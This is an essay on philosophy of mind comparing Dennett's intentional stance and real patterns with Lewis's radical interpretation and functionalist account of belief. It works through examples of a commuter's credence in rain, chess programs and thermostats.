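Daniel Dennett holds that the commuter thinks a dry day is more likely than rain if the best way to predict what she does includes supposing that she thinks so. He starts with her situation and asks what a sensible person in it would believe, want and do, rather than starting with a ranking of gambles or a list of comparative beliefs.

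### Three ways to predict a move

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines that we are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. We could take any of three stances towards it.

- *The physical stance*: we work out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation.
- *The design stance*: we find out how the machine is designed, including its program, and assume that each part will do its job. We can then follow the program's instructions to the next move, without caring what the parts are made of.
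- *The intentional stance*: we assume that the machine will make the best move it can, given the rules, its goals and its information about the board. We then look for that move ourselves.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The easier stances are riskier. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, but if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to use physics to predict what it will do. The intentional stance also fails when a machine works as designed but the design is poor.

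Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the procedure for the third stance:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

In the second step, we ascribe belief in all the truths that matter to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room doesn't usually form a belief about the ratio of spectacles to trousers, although she could easily work it out. To ascribe a false belief, we need a special explanation of how the agent came to hold it, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. If a friend has misled the commuter into believing it would be dry, for example, she may rightly believe that he told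 her so and that he usually knows. In the third step, we ascribe basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and then desires for whatever the agent thinks will help to satisfy them.

Suppose the commuter has heard a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. She ought to believe that it will probably stay dry, that the umbrella would protect her if it didn't, and that she would have to carry it all day. She ought to want to be dry and to have her hands free. To predict what she will do, we also need to know how much she minds getting wet. If she is wearing an old coat and has no meetings, we predict that she will leave the umbrella behind. We assume that she is perfectly rational and lower that estimate only when we have to, so if she takes the umbrella after all, we first suspect that she has heard a later forecast or cares about something we overlooked.

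A choice depends on beliefs and desires together, which was a difficulty for the representation theorems, and Dennett's procedure offers a way round it. His example is a man standing under a tree. To infer from this that the man believes it is raining, we have to assume that he wants to stay dry. To infer that he wants to stay dry, we have to assume that he believes the tree will shelter him. Ramsey separated beliefs from desires with carefully chosen gambles. Dennett separates them by presuming that people generally believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances, and he thinks natural selection justifies the presumption. His method is much less exact than Ramsey's, but it uses evidence that the theorems leave out, such as what the commuter has heard on the radio.

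### The program that gets its queen out early

In an essay in *Brainstorms* (1981 edition), Dennett recalls a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the rival program, because they could expect to chase its exposed queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant, even roughly, that the queen should come out early. Its tendency to move the queen early emerged from how its processes worked together.

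Suppose a chess program gives each position a score that increases with the number of squares its pieces attack. A queen can attack more squares than any other piece, so moving the queen into the open raises the score. If the program looks only a few moves ahead, it doesn't detect the moves it will lose retreating the queen when less valuable pieces attack. A programmer who wanted to stop the program from bringing its queen out early could search the code for an instruction to do so and never find one.

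If Dennett is right about what makes an ascription correct, the program had the belief its designer ascribed to it, even though it didn't explicitly encode that belief. The case doesn't show that a belief can exist without any inner state that realises it, because the scoring rule and the search together cause the early queen moves. A functionalist could say that the whole program realises the belief, just as a whole state of the robot Robo's "bel" compartment realised a set of credences. Someone who thinks that every belief requires an inner representation could reply that the designer was speaking loosely. The example is more persuasive for the narrower claim that we can't infer a matching inner item from an ascription's predictive success.

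Dennett allowed that such items might exist. *True Believers* distinguishes two empirical claims. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he thought we had confirmed beyond doubt. The second is that another pattern of roughly the same shape, inside the brain, produces the first. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the second claim, held that we think in an inner language and that beliefs correspond to sentences in it. Dennett expected a diluted version of this to prove true, because a finite brain can learn new behaviour and vocabulary almost without limit, and human language is our only model of a representational system that could make this possible. But he insisted that doubting the second pattern is no reason to doubt the first.

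### The lectern and the thermostat

If successful prediction is enough for belief, it may seem everything has beliefs. Dennett considers the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and so predict that it won't move. The prediction is right, but we already knew that, and we invented the belief and the desire to fit.

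A thermostat is a harder case because it responds to its surroundings. We might say that it turns on the boiler because it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he points out that they are hardly about heat or boilers. If we connected the same device to different equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We can ascribe to it only the beliefs that *something* is too much one way or the other and that a certain action will correct it.

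Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each of its belief-like states can now arise in more ways and contribute to more decisions, and it becomes harder to find another job that the device could do without internal changes. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and we then say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

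Dennett sees no point at which a thermostat, made gradually more complex, becomes a real believer. On his view, people differ from thermostats only in degree, though enormously. His theory seems to be only about behaviour, but it has consequences for what is inside a believer, because he thinks that only a system with a complicated inner organisation could be as versatile as a person. Philosophers have challenged this claim with imaginary machines that look up every response in a table.

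Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal does what it thinks will provide food describes something the cases have in common that a physiological account would leave out. The thermostat does badly on this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

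### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six small pictures, labelled A to F, to explain what he means by a pattern. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. A program alternated ten black dots with ten white dots along each row, starting with black, to produce five black bars, but it also added random noise.

The simplest way to send someone one of these pictures is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or 900 answers to yes-or-no questions. If there isn't much noise, it takes fewer bits to send "bars of ten black and ten white, with the following exceptions" and then list them. We can estimate how many fewer with Claude Shannon's formula for the information in random errors. If a proportion n of the dots have the wrong colour, the shortest list of exceptions takes about −n·log₂(n) − (1 − n)·log₂(1 − n) bits per dot.

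| Picture | Noise rate | Wrong dots (about) | Bits for the exceptions (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few dozen more bits, so the message is shorter than the full list for every picture except F. Half the dots in F are wrong, and it looks like pure noise.

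According to Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them item by item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He bases this on Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that has no such description. F therefore contains no bars, even though the same program printed it. B does contain bars, and would still contain them if we rewrote its dots as a string of letters and digits in which no human could see any order.

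His next example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, will stay as it is if exactly two are, and will be off otherwise. This rule lets us calculate the grid's future perfectly, but there are also shortcuts. An arrangement of five cells called a glider reappears one square away diagonally after every four ticks. To find its position after 100 ticks, we can move it 25 squares diagonally instead of applying the rule to every cell 100 times. The shortcut fails if the glider runs into something.

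In principle, we could build a computer out of gliders and similar parts, and a computer can play chess. Dennett imagines one that plays against itself on a grid with trillions of cells. We could predict White's next move by calculating the state of every cell through several hundred thousand ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method is far quicker, though it may fail because the program plays badly or stray debris wrecks the machine. The pattern in this example is not an extra object hidden behind the cells, but someone who watched only the cells could easily fail to notice the chess game.

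### Real, but not inside the head

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A hoop's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle, so we would never find it by taking the hoop apart. We calculate its position from the hoop's mass and shape, and use it to predict when the hoop will fall over. In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), Dennett used the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's terms for two kinds of theoretical entity. We define *abstracta*, such as centres of gravity, by calculation from other things. *Illata* are concrete items that a theory posits, and an inner sentence that caused behaviour would be one. Dennett classes the beliefs and desires we ordinarily ascribe to each other as abstracta.

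An abstraction needs more than an exact definition to be worth taking seriously. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it is useless. We take centres of gravity seriously because they help us represent real forces, and Dennett thinks beliefs deserve to be taken seriously for a similar reason, since they let us predict a great deal of behaviour from little information.

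He also holds that such patterns have causal powers. A restaurant in New York with a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd than a restaurant in Tokyo with the same sign, and we predict the difference better from what people will believe when they see the sign than from the style of its lettering. For Dennett, discovering a predictive pattern like this *is* discovering a causal power. He can therefore agree that Christensen's party guest does well because she is confident. But this claim is weaker than Fodor's, which is that a particular item in her brain causes her to do well.

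Many philosophers have read Dennett as an instrumentalist, someone who thinks that talk of beliefs is a tool for prediction and doesn't describe anything real. His 1971 paper encouraged this reading. In it, he dismissed the question of whether the chess computer really has beliefs, because his definition didn't imply that it did, and he called the choice of stance pragmatic. Robert Nozick illustrated the problem by imagining Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth, and so could predict our behaviour without mentioning beliefs. If we have beliefs only because observers need to ascribe them, we seem to have none from the Martians' point of view.

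Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and correctly predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They would still miss the pattern if they didn't know that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. The success or failure of the intentional stance is an objective fact, even though we choose whether to adopt it.

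This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs depend on who is interpreting. It is less effective against a critic who accepts that the pattern is objective but denies that having it is the same as having beliefs. Lewis, for example, also requires states that play the roles of belief and desire. Dennett's comparison of beliefs with centres of gravity doesn't settle the matter either. Peter Smith regarded centres of gravity as useful fictions, Fred Dretske regarded them as perfectly real, and both thought this counted against Dennett. Dennett called his position a mild realism and said it was clearer than either label. Millhouse (2021) still finds it unclear how realist the account is, and proposes a tighter criterion, on which a physical system clearly has a pattern only if a short program can translate its states into that pattern. This would rule out an interpreter's claim to find a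 chess game in random dots using an enormous codebook written for the purpose.

### Two interpreters with equal records

The criterion allows the same data to contain more than one pattern. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. If both allow for their errors when they accept odds, both get rich. Dennett sees no ground for saying that only one of the patterns is real.

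He then has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but sometimes they predict different actions, even about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Each is right on some of these occasions, and their successes show no trend that either could use to improve his scheme. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* quotes Dennett's 2018 remark that one interpretation sometimes turns out to be substantially better, "but don't count on it".

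We can construct a similar case about the commuter's credences. Brown thinks that the commuter's confidence in rain follows the forecast, and Jones thinks that it follows the look of the sky. Over 100 mornings, they make the same prediction about the umbrella on 80 and are right on 76 of those. On the other 20, each is right ten times, and nothing about those mornings lets us predict who will be right. Each is therefore right on 86 of the 100 mornings. On a morning with a good forecast and a dark sky, Brown gives the commuter a credence of 0.2 in rain, and Jones gives her 0.6. By Dennett's standard, perhaps neither is mistaken.

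This view goes further than Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Brown and Jones expect her to do different things, so the credences they attribute to her don't differ only in their units. By contrast, the interpreter who used state-dependent utilities always made the same predictions about the commuter as we did.

An obvious objection is that, in the last seconds before Ella acts, something in her brain or movements will surely favour one interpreter. Dennett accepts this, but says that anyone who uses such details has left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Both interpreters expected to make some errors, so one more doesn't refute either of them. In the commuter's case, this reply seems to dismiss such evidence too quickly. If we found that the processes leading to her choice always used the look of the sky and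 never the forecast, it would be odd not to count that in Jones's favour. Dennett himself says only that this kind of indeterminacy is a stable possibility if Fodor is wrong about what produces the pattern, so evidence from inside the head does bear on how much indeterminacy there is.

Dennett also expects radically different interpretations of a person to be so rare that we can ignore them in practice. He borrows a comparison from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who noted that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. This is reassuring about whether the commuter believes she owns an umbrella, since that belief is connected with so much else she does, but less so about whether her credence in rain is 0.3 or 0.35, because very few of her choices depend on the difference.

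### How many digits behaviour can support

Dennett says little about degrees of belief in these essays, but in *True Believers* he warns that language can make our attitudes look more definite than they are. He imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and is asked "How many?" Similarly, if we ask the commuter for the percentage chance of rain, she may be able to give a number even though no number describes what she thought before we asked.

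We can still apply his criterion to decide when numbers are worth using. They add nothing to a prediction about a single morning, because we only need to know that the commuter thinks it will probably stay dry and doesn't much mind getting wet.

Numbers become useful when the same opinions guide many different choices. Suppose the commuter might face any of 40 choices, such as those about umbrellas, picnics, washing lines and bets, in any of 50 kinds of weather. Each choice has a threshold, the credence in rain above which she takes the cautious option (0.4 for the umbrella). A complete list of what she would do has 40 × 50 = 2,000 entries of one bit each.

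An interpreter can sort her credences and thresholds into grades instead of listing them all. If her credence is in a higher grade than the threshold, he predicts caution, and if it is in a lower grade, he predicts she will take the risk. If they are in the same grade, he can't tell, so he has to record her choice separately. With two grades, he is using something like plain belief and desire, since she either expects rain or doesn't, and minds it either a lot or a little. With ten grades, he is in effect stating her credences to one decimal place. The table assumes that her credences and thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that she never makes a mistake.

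| Grades | Bits to state the 90 grades | Choices recorded separately | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 10 | 299 | 200 | 499 |
| 100 | 598 | 20 | 618 |
| 1,000 | 897 | 2 | 899 |

All the graded descriptions are shorter than the full list, so they all describe real patterns by Dennett's criterion. But the description with ten grades is less than half as long as the one with two. Adding a second decimal place makes the description longer again, because the extra digits add more length than they remove elsewhere. On these assumptions, her behaviour supports a credence of about 0.3 and gives us no reason to ask whether it is really 0.31.

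If the commuter is less consistent, the numbers lose most of their advantage. If she acts against her own thresholds a fifth of the time, we have to list those exceptions too. The description with ten grades then takes about 1,800 bits and the one with two grades about 1,810, while one with 100 grades would take about 2,050, more than the full list. A bookmaker who quotes odds all day and rarely makes a mistake could support finer credences than the commuter, while a thermostat with one threshold and one switch would support none.

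Compression helps much less against the state-dependent interpreter, who needs only a few more numbers than we do. To rule him out, Dennett would have to rely on the second step of his procedure, and therefore on an assumption about what the commuter's evidence supports, which nobody can infer from her choices.

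## Lewis: beliefs as states picked out by the best scheme of interpretation

Dennett's method depends on an assumption about what a person's evidence supports. David Lewis makes that assumption one of the principles that settle what the person believes. He also requires more than Dennett does for a person to have beliefs and desires, because he takes them to be inner states that cause behaviour.

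### From Karl's physics to Karl's mind

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. We know how every part of him moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of his particles, his entire physical history, and what causes what. We don't yet know anything about his mind. From the physical facts we have to derive his beliefs and desires, both in our words and in his, and the meanings of his sentences. Beliefs and desires come in degrees, so a solution includes Karl's credences and utilities.

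Lewis wants to know how, and how completely, the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl believes. He uses the interpreter who knows all the physical facts only to make that question vivid. Nobody could actually do what this interpreter does, and Lewis isn't proposing a way to find out what people think. He assumes that two physically identical Karls couldn't differ in their beliefs. So if the physical facts leave open whether Karl's credence in rain is 0.3 or 0.35, no other fact decides it.

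Lewis's interpreter starts with less than Ramsey or Savage did. Their theorems begin with preferences between gambles or acts, but Lewis begins with what he calls raw behaviour, such as the path of Karl's fingers. Whether Karl is signing a cheque depends on his intentions as well as how his fingers move, so the interpreter has to derive it. In the commuter's case, the interpreter knows at first only that her hand doesn't close round the umbrella's handle, and has to derive that she has chosen to risk getting wet.

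### The six principles

The *Rationalization Principle* requires that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl give him good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis states this in terms of decision theory. We list the ways Karl could behave at some moment, so that he must do exactly one of them. The one he does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, according to the credences and utilities we ascribe to him. If the commuter leaves her umbrella, we can satisfy the principle by ascribing to her either a credence of 0.3 in rain and her usual utilities, or a credence of 0.9 in rain and a passion for getting soaked.

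Under the *Principle of Charity*, we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want, which counts against the second interpretation. Lewis expects the objection that this is only our opinion of what Karl ought to believe, and replies that we would hardly do better to use an opinion we don't hold.

Lewis prefers a version of Charity that allows for differences in evidence over a crude version that would give Karl our own beliefs. Some common method of reasoning must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. Some common set of basic values must also yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his.

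Suppose we have heard this morning's forecast, which puts the chance of rain at 70%, but the commuter has heard only last night's, which put it at 30%. The crude version would give her a credence of 0.7. The better version gives her 0.3, because we would have made the same mistake in her place. We want to carry an umbrella today and she doesn't, but the same basic wish for comfort explains both desires. Lewis asks only for an approximate match, since training can affect a person's method and values. Karl, for example, may never have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, or may have learned to like raw eel.

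Charity therefore gives us a reason to reject the interpretation that combines a credence of 0.6 in rain with state-dependent utilities, though it may not rule out every rival of this kind.

The other four principles concern Karl's language.

- *Truthfulness*: Karl's attitudes should include those that make up a convention of speaking truthfully, such as a wish not to shout his word for "lion" unless a lion is present.
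- *Generativity*: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should yield the meanings of all his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy, the sentences we could get him to utter should mostly express things he believes.
- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires should be the same, and of the same strength, whether we express them in his language or in ours.

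Donald Davidson, to whom Lewis was responding, started with the sentences Karl believes and tried to derive their meanings and the content of his beliefs together. Lewis thinks this puts too much weight on language. He would first use Rationalization and Charity to derive all of Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and history of evidence, treating his speech as bodily movement like any other. He would then use Truthfulness and Generativity to derive the meanings of Karl's sentences, and finally the Triangle Principle to express Karl's attitudes in Karl's own language. If we couldn't split the problem into steps without losing information, we would have to look for the complete solution that best balances all six principles. Lewis wouldn't regard that as much of a defeat, because the imaginary interpreter can try every solution.

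In this order of solution, we settle the commuter's credence before we know what her words mean. If she says the chance of rain is "fifty-fifty", her saying so is one more piece of behaviour to explain, and the best explanation may be that she says it whenever she isn't sure.

### Defining belief by its causes and effects

Lewis thinks these principles belong to common-sense psychology, or folk psychology, the shared understanding that lets us predict and explain one another. He also thinks this understanding gives words such as "belief" and "desire" their meaning. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) uses a detective story to show how a theory can define its own terms.

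A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe, and so on. We have never heard these three names before, but we understand them by the end of the story, because each stands for whoever did the things the detective describes. If we then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively did these things, and that nobody else did, we have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

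We can define mental terms in the same way. Suppose, unrealistically, that common-sense psychology consisted of one long claim: forecasts of rain tend to put people in state b, past soakings tend to put them in state d, and people who are in both states tend to take umbrellas. The belief that it will rain is then the first member, and the dislike of getting wet the second, of the one pair of states that has these causes and effects. The definition covers both terms at once and describes the states only by how they are connected with forecasts, soakings, umbrellas and each other. In general, if T[t₁, …, tₙ] states the whole theory using n mental terms, then

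(t₁, …, tₙ) = the unique (x₁, …, xₙ) such that T[x₁, …, xₙ].

If neuroscientists discovered that a certain pattern of neural activity occupies the first role, that pattern would therefore *be* the belief that it will rain. The definition alone doesn't imply that the state is neural. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis says that as far as the definition goes, the state might have been a pattern of charges on a silicon chip or the jangling of a huge number of beer cans.

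The theory doesn't have to be exactly right. If the detective said Y was in the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, Y is still Peacock. Similarly, a state can deserve the name "belief" if it comes close enough to occupying the role and nothing else comes closer. In 1972 Lewis proposed just collecting the platitudes everyone knows about mental states. By 1994 he thought the task would be harder than that, and compared our knowledge of folk psychology to our knowledge of grammar, where we can tell which sentences are grammatical but most of us can't state the rules.

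Lewis excludes specialised scientific discoveries from the principles, because a definition that relied on them would no longer define what we ordinarily mean by "belief". He therefore has to show that decision theory isn't one of them. He describes it as a systematic statement of "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". We all know that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and that they accept a larger risk for a larger prize. On his view, the rule of expected utility makes this knowledge precise.

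But few people would recognise a sum of utilities weighted by credences as something they already knew. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* quotes a 1973 letter in which Lewis says that a person need only be able to recognise the principles as things he believed all along, once someone has formulated and explained them. It isn't clear that everyone would recognise the rule of expected utility in this way. Most of the people who answered Kahneman and Tversky's questions gave a guaranteed prize more weight than the rule allows, and many of them might say, after hearing the rule explained, that they had never believed it.

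The people who gave those answers may still have credences, because Lewis thought that decision theory describes an ideal we only approximate, and that folk psychology attributes only a modicum of rationality to people. But the results make it harder to say exactly which theory the definition should use. If the best account of common sense included a risk function, an interpreter might have to assign the commuter a credence of 0.2 in rain instead of the 0.3 she has on Lewis's version.

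Lewis also answers the objection that a link between a theorem and the mind must be either an unsupported empirical claim or an uninteresting stipulation. He thinks folk psychology contributes both a definition, that a person's beliefs and desires must more or less conform to the principles, and an empirical claim, that nearly every human being has states that do. Thousands of years of successful prediction support the empirical claim, and the definition isn't a mere stipulation if it captures what we already meant. This seems to me a better answer than Maher's because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences satisfying Savage's axioms.

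### A faulty calculator and an untypical Karl

In a postscript to the essay about Karl, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) wrote that he had been wrong to ask only about Karl, because if Karl is human, his beliefs depend partly on what states like his do in other human beings.

Lewis draws an analogy with a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A hardware state, S, counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the role it plays in calculators of this model. Suppose one calculator has a manufacturing defect. It can still get into S, but S doesn't play its usual role there. If we examined only this calculator, we would have no reason to connect S with that number. Lewis thinks we would still be right to say that the calculator has 6099241494 in register 17 when it is in S.

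Karl might be like the defective calculator. He might believe that he is a fool and want to be famous, even though the best interpretation of Karl considered alone would include neither attitude. He has both attitudes if he is in two states that, in human beings generally, are best interpreted as that belief and that desire.

To say this, Lewis needs a *scheme of interpretation*, a function that assigns attitudes to people according to their total physical states. The best scheme is the one that conforms best to the principles over all members of the kind, at all times, including the ways they might have been. Karl's attitudes are the ones this scheme assigns to him, even if they make poor sense of his own behaviour.

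For example, suppose 100 people with the commuter's utilities are in brain state N, and 98 of them leave their umbrellas at home. The other two, one of whom is Karl, have a fault elsewhere in the brain that makes them go back for their umbrellas. A scheme that interprets N as a credence of 0.3 in rain makes sense of 98 choices, and a scheme that interprets it as a credence of 0.6 makes sense of two. The first scheme is better, so Karl has a credence of 0.3, although he behaves like someone who expects rain.

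Karl's *total* physical state includes the fault, so a third scheme could assign a credence of 0.6 in rain to people in N who have the fault and 0.3 to people in N who don't. This scheme would make sense of all 100 choices, and on it Karl would expect rain after all. Lewis seems to exclude such schemes when he says, in brackets, that a scheme might, and he thinks should, simply identify certain attitudes with certain partial physical states. N is a partial state that Karl shares with the other 99. If having a credence of 0.3 in rain is being in N, then Karl has that credence, whatever the fault makes him do. The calculator example depends on the same point, since S is a state that defective and normal calculators share.

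According to the postscript, therefore, a person has a belief or desire only if they are in a physical state that typically plays the corresponding role in members of their kind. It is not enough that a pattern of belief and desire would make sense of what they do.

The role includes what a person would do in situations that never arise. In a formula that Elliott quotes from another of Lewis's 1983 papers, a probability function P and a utility function U fit a person only if, whatever evidence e she might receive, she would then do what has the highest expected utility according to U and her revised probabilities, P given e. Elliott gives the example of a man whose fear of clowns consists partly in a disposition to run away from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never encounters a clown.

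Such possibilities narrow the range of credences that fit. If we know only that the commuter has her usual utilities and leaves her umbrella behind, her credence in rain could be anything below 0.4. But suppose she might also have heard a worrying forecast, twice as likely before rain as before a dry day, or a reassuring one, twice as likely before a dry day as before rain.

| What she hears | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.2 |
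|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30, leaves it | 0.20, leaves it |
| Worrying forecast | 0.46, takes it | 0.33, leaves it |
| Reassuring forecast | 0.18, leaves it | 0.11, leaves it |

If the worrying forecast would have made her take the umbrella, her credence beforehand was at least 0.25. She may never hear either forecast, but if people in her state would respond this way, the state is a poor candidate for a credence of 0.2. Elliott complains that many critics treat Charity as a test of Karl's actual evidence and Rationalization as a separate test of his actual behaviour, and so leave out what he would have done if his evidence had been different.

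Judging states by what they typically do also lets Lewis ascribe credences to people who can't act on them. In *Reduction of Mind* he allows that a total and incurable paralytic could have a rich mental life. He could likewise say that the two monks who are indifferent to everything have different opinions about rain if one is in a brain state that typically makes people take their umbrellas and the other is in a state that typically makes people leave them behind.

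A drawback of this view is that Karl's beliefs depend partly on other people. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, points out that, on this view, two people who are exactly alike inside could have different beliefs if they belonged to different kinds. If most people had Karl's fault, N might no longer be a credence of 0.3 in anyone. Lewis accepts this as a compromise between the intuition that a mental state can occasionally fail to have its usual effects and the intuition that Karl's mental states depend on what Karl himself is like. He adds that exceptions are necessarily rare, because a state that usually failed to have the effects of a belief wouldn't be that belief.

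It may also be unclear which kind Karl belongs to. Lewis says that if human brains turned out to differ greatly in their wiring, the relevant kind might contain only Karl as he is and as he might have been, and the appeal to other people would make little difference.

### One map or many sentences

The state N in the example was a credence in rain and nothing else. Lewis doesn't think there has to be any such state. He says attitudes are partial states of a person, but a partial state can be as large as everything the person believes and wants.

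*Reduction of Mind* explains this with a piece of paper from which we can learn, among other things, that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne). If the paper is a page of writing, we may be able to cut out a strip that contains exactly this information. If it is a map, we can't, because any piece that shows the two suburbs will also show something about their size, shape and common border. If we break up a hologram of the map, each piece still shows the whole arrangement, but in less detail.

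If Fodor is right that we think in an inner language, our beliefs are like the page of writing. Lewis holds that folk psychology leaves open whether he is right. If our beliefs are more like a map, Lewis thinks that "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and that we have beliefs in the way that we have the blues or the shivers. We could still say that a person has the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, meaning that her map, whatever else is on it, shows Collingwood there. But countless different maps would show that, and Lewis denies that having some such map or other is the kind of state that can cause anything. Her whole map causes her to walk east from Fitzroy.

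We can interpret credences in the same way. If the commuter leaves the umbrella because she has a credence of 0.3 in rain, the cause may be a single state that realises all her credences together. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) accordingly uses a probability function to give the content of a person's whole system of beliefs, rather than of each belief separately.

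Suppose the commuter has opinions only about rain and a train strike, and thinks neither makes the other more likely. The table describes her whole system before and after she hears the worrying forecast.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and a strike | 0.045 | 0.069 |
| Rain, no strike | 0.255 | 0.392 |
| Dry, with a strike | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| Dry, no strike | 0.595 | 0.458 |

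Her credence in rain is the sum of the first two rows, so it rises from 0.3 to about 0.46. The table has no row for rain, and there may be no part of her brain for it. The rows needn't correspond to parts of her brain either, since the table only describes what the whole state does.

We couldn't have a separate inner item for every credence in any case. With ten yes-or-no questions instead of two, there are 1,024 possibilities and 2^1,024 propositions, or more than 10^308, and the commuter's system gives a credence to each. A believer in inner sentences can reply that we store a few opinions and work out the rest when we need them. Lewis doesn't rule this out. In a 1986 letter quoted in Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, he says that the belief system no doubt splits into smaller states somehow, but that folk psychology gives no good guidance on how. If neuroscientists found a separate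 state for each of the commuter's main opinions, the discovery would show how her beliefs are realised and wouldn't conflict with Lewis's account.

Lewis also doesn't require explicit encoding. In another letter, from 1983, he compares the contents we assign to belief states with the numbers we assign to temperatures. Both help us keep track of what causes what. A kettle at 100 degrees doesn't represent the number 100, and similarly a state can be a credence of 0.3 in rain without containing anything that encodes the value 0.3.

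Stalnaker agrees that folk psychology doesn't settle how the brain represents things, but he rejects Lewis's claim that "beliefs" is a bogus plural. He argues that "beliefs" refers to the propositions a person believes, not to whatever represents them, and that even a single map represents many propositions. He seems right about the word. But propositions don't cause actions, such as leaving an umbrella at home, so his point doesn't affect Lewis's claim that the cause may be one undivided state.

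Stalnaker also separates this claim from two others that philosophers call "holism". One, which he and Lewis both accept, is that we have to explain what the whole system represents before we can explain what its parts represent. The other is that any small change in a person's beliefs alters the content of nearly all of them, which would make it very hard to explain how people change their minds or disagree about just one thing. Stalnaker thinks this second doctrine is pernicious, and he points out that a map needn't have this feature. If we swap Collingwood and Fitzroy, most of what the map shows stays the same. Likewise, the forecast changes all four numbers in the table of the commuter's credences, but her credence in a strike stays at 0.15.

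### What Lewis requires inside that Dennett does not

Neither Lewis nor Dennett requires a separate inner item for each belief, and both use standards of rationality to decide what someone believes. Dennett applies those standards to the person, looking for the beliefs and desires that best predict what she does. Lewis criticises this general approach in *Reduction of Mind*, where he attributes it to an unnamed behaviourist. He instead interprets a state inside the person, looking for the beliefs and desires that would make the best sense of the behaviour this state tends to cause.

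This affects what we mean when we say a belief causes something. Lewis can identify a concrete cause, the neural state that occupies the belief's role, whereas Dennett relies on a predictive pattern.

Dennett expects anything as versatile as a person to have a complicated inner organisation, but he sees this as a consequence of its versatility. For Lewis, having an inner state with the right typical causes and effects is part of what it is to have beliefs.

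Lewis's requirement can count against ascriptions that Dennett would accept. Lewis could agree that the whole chess program realised the belief that it should get its queen out early. But he also expects beliefs to change with evidence. If the program would keep moving its queen early however many games it lost that way, that tendency is much less like a belief.

On Lewis's view, evidence from inside the head can also settle disputes that might have no answer on Dennett's. For example, Jones thought the commuter's confidence in rain follows the sky, while Brown thought it follows the forecast. If the state that controls her choices changes with the sky and never with the forecast, and the same is true of other people, then Jones's interpretation fits the state's causes better.

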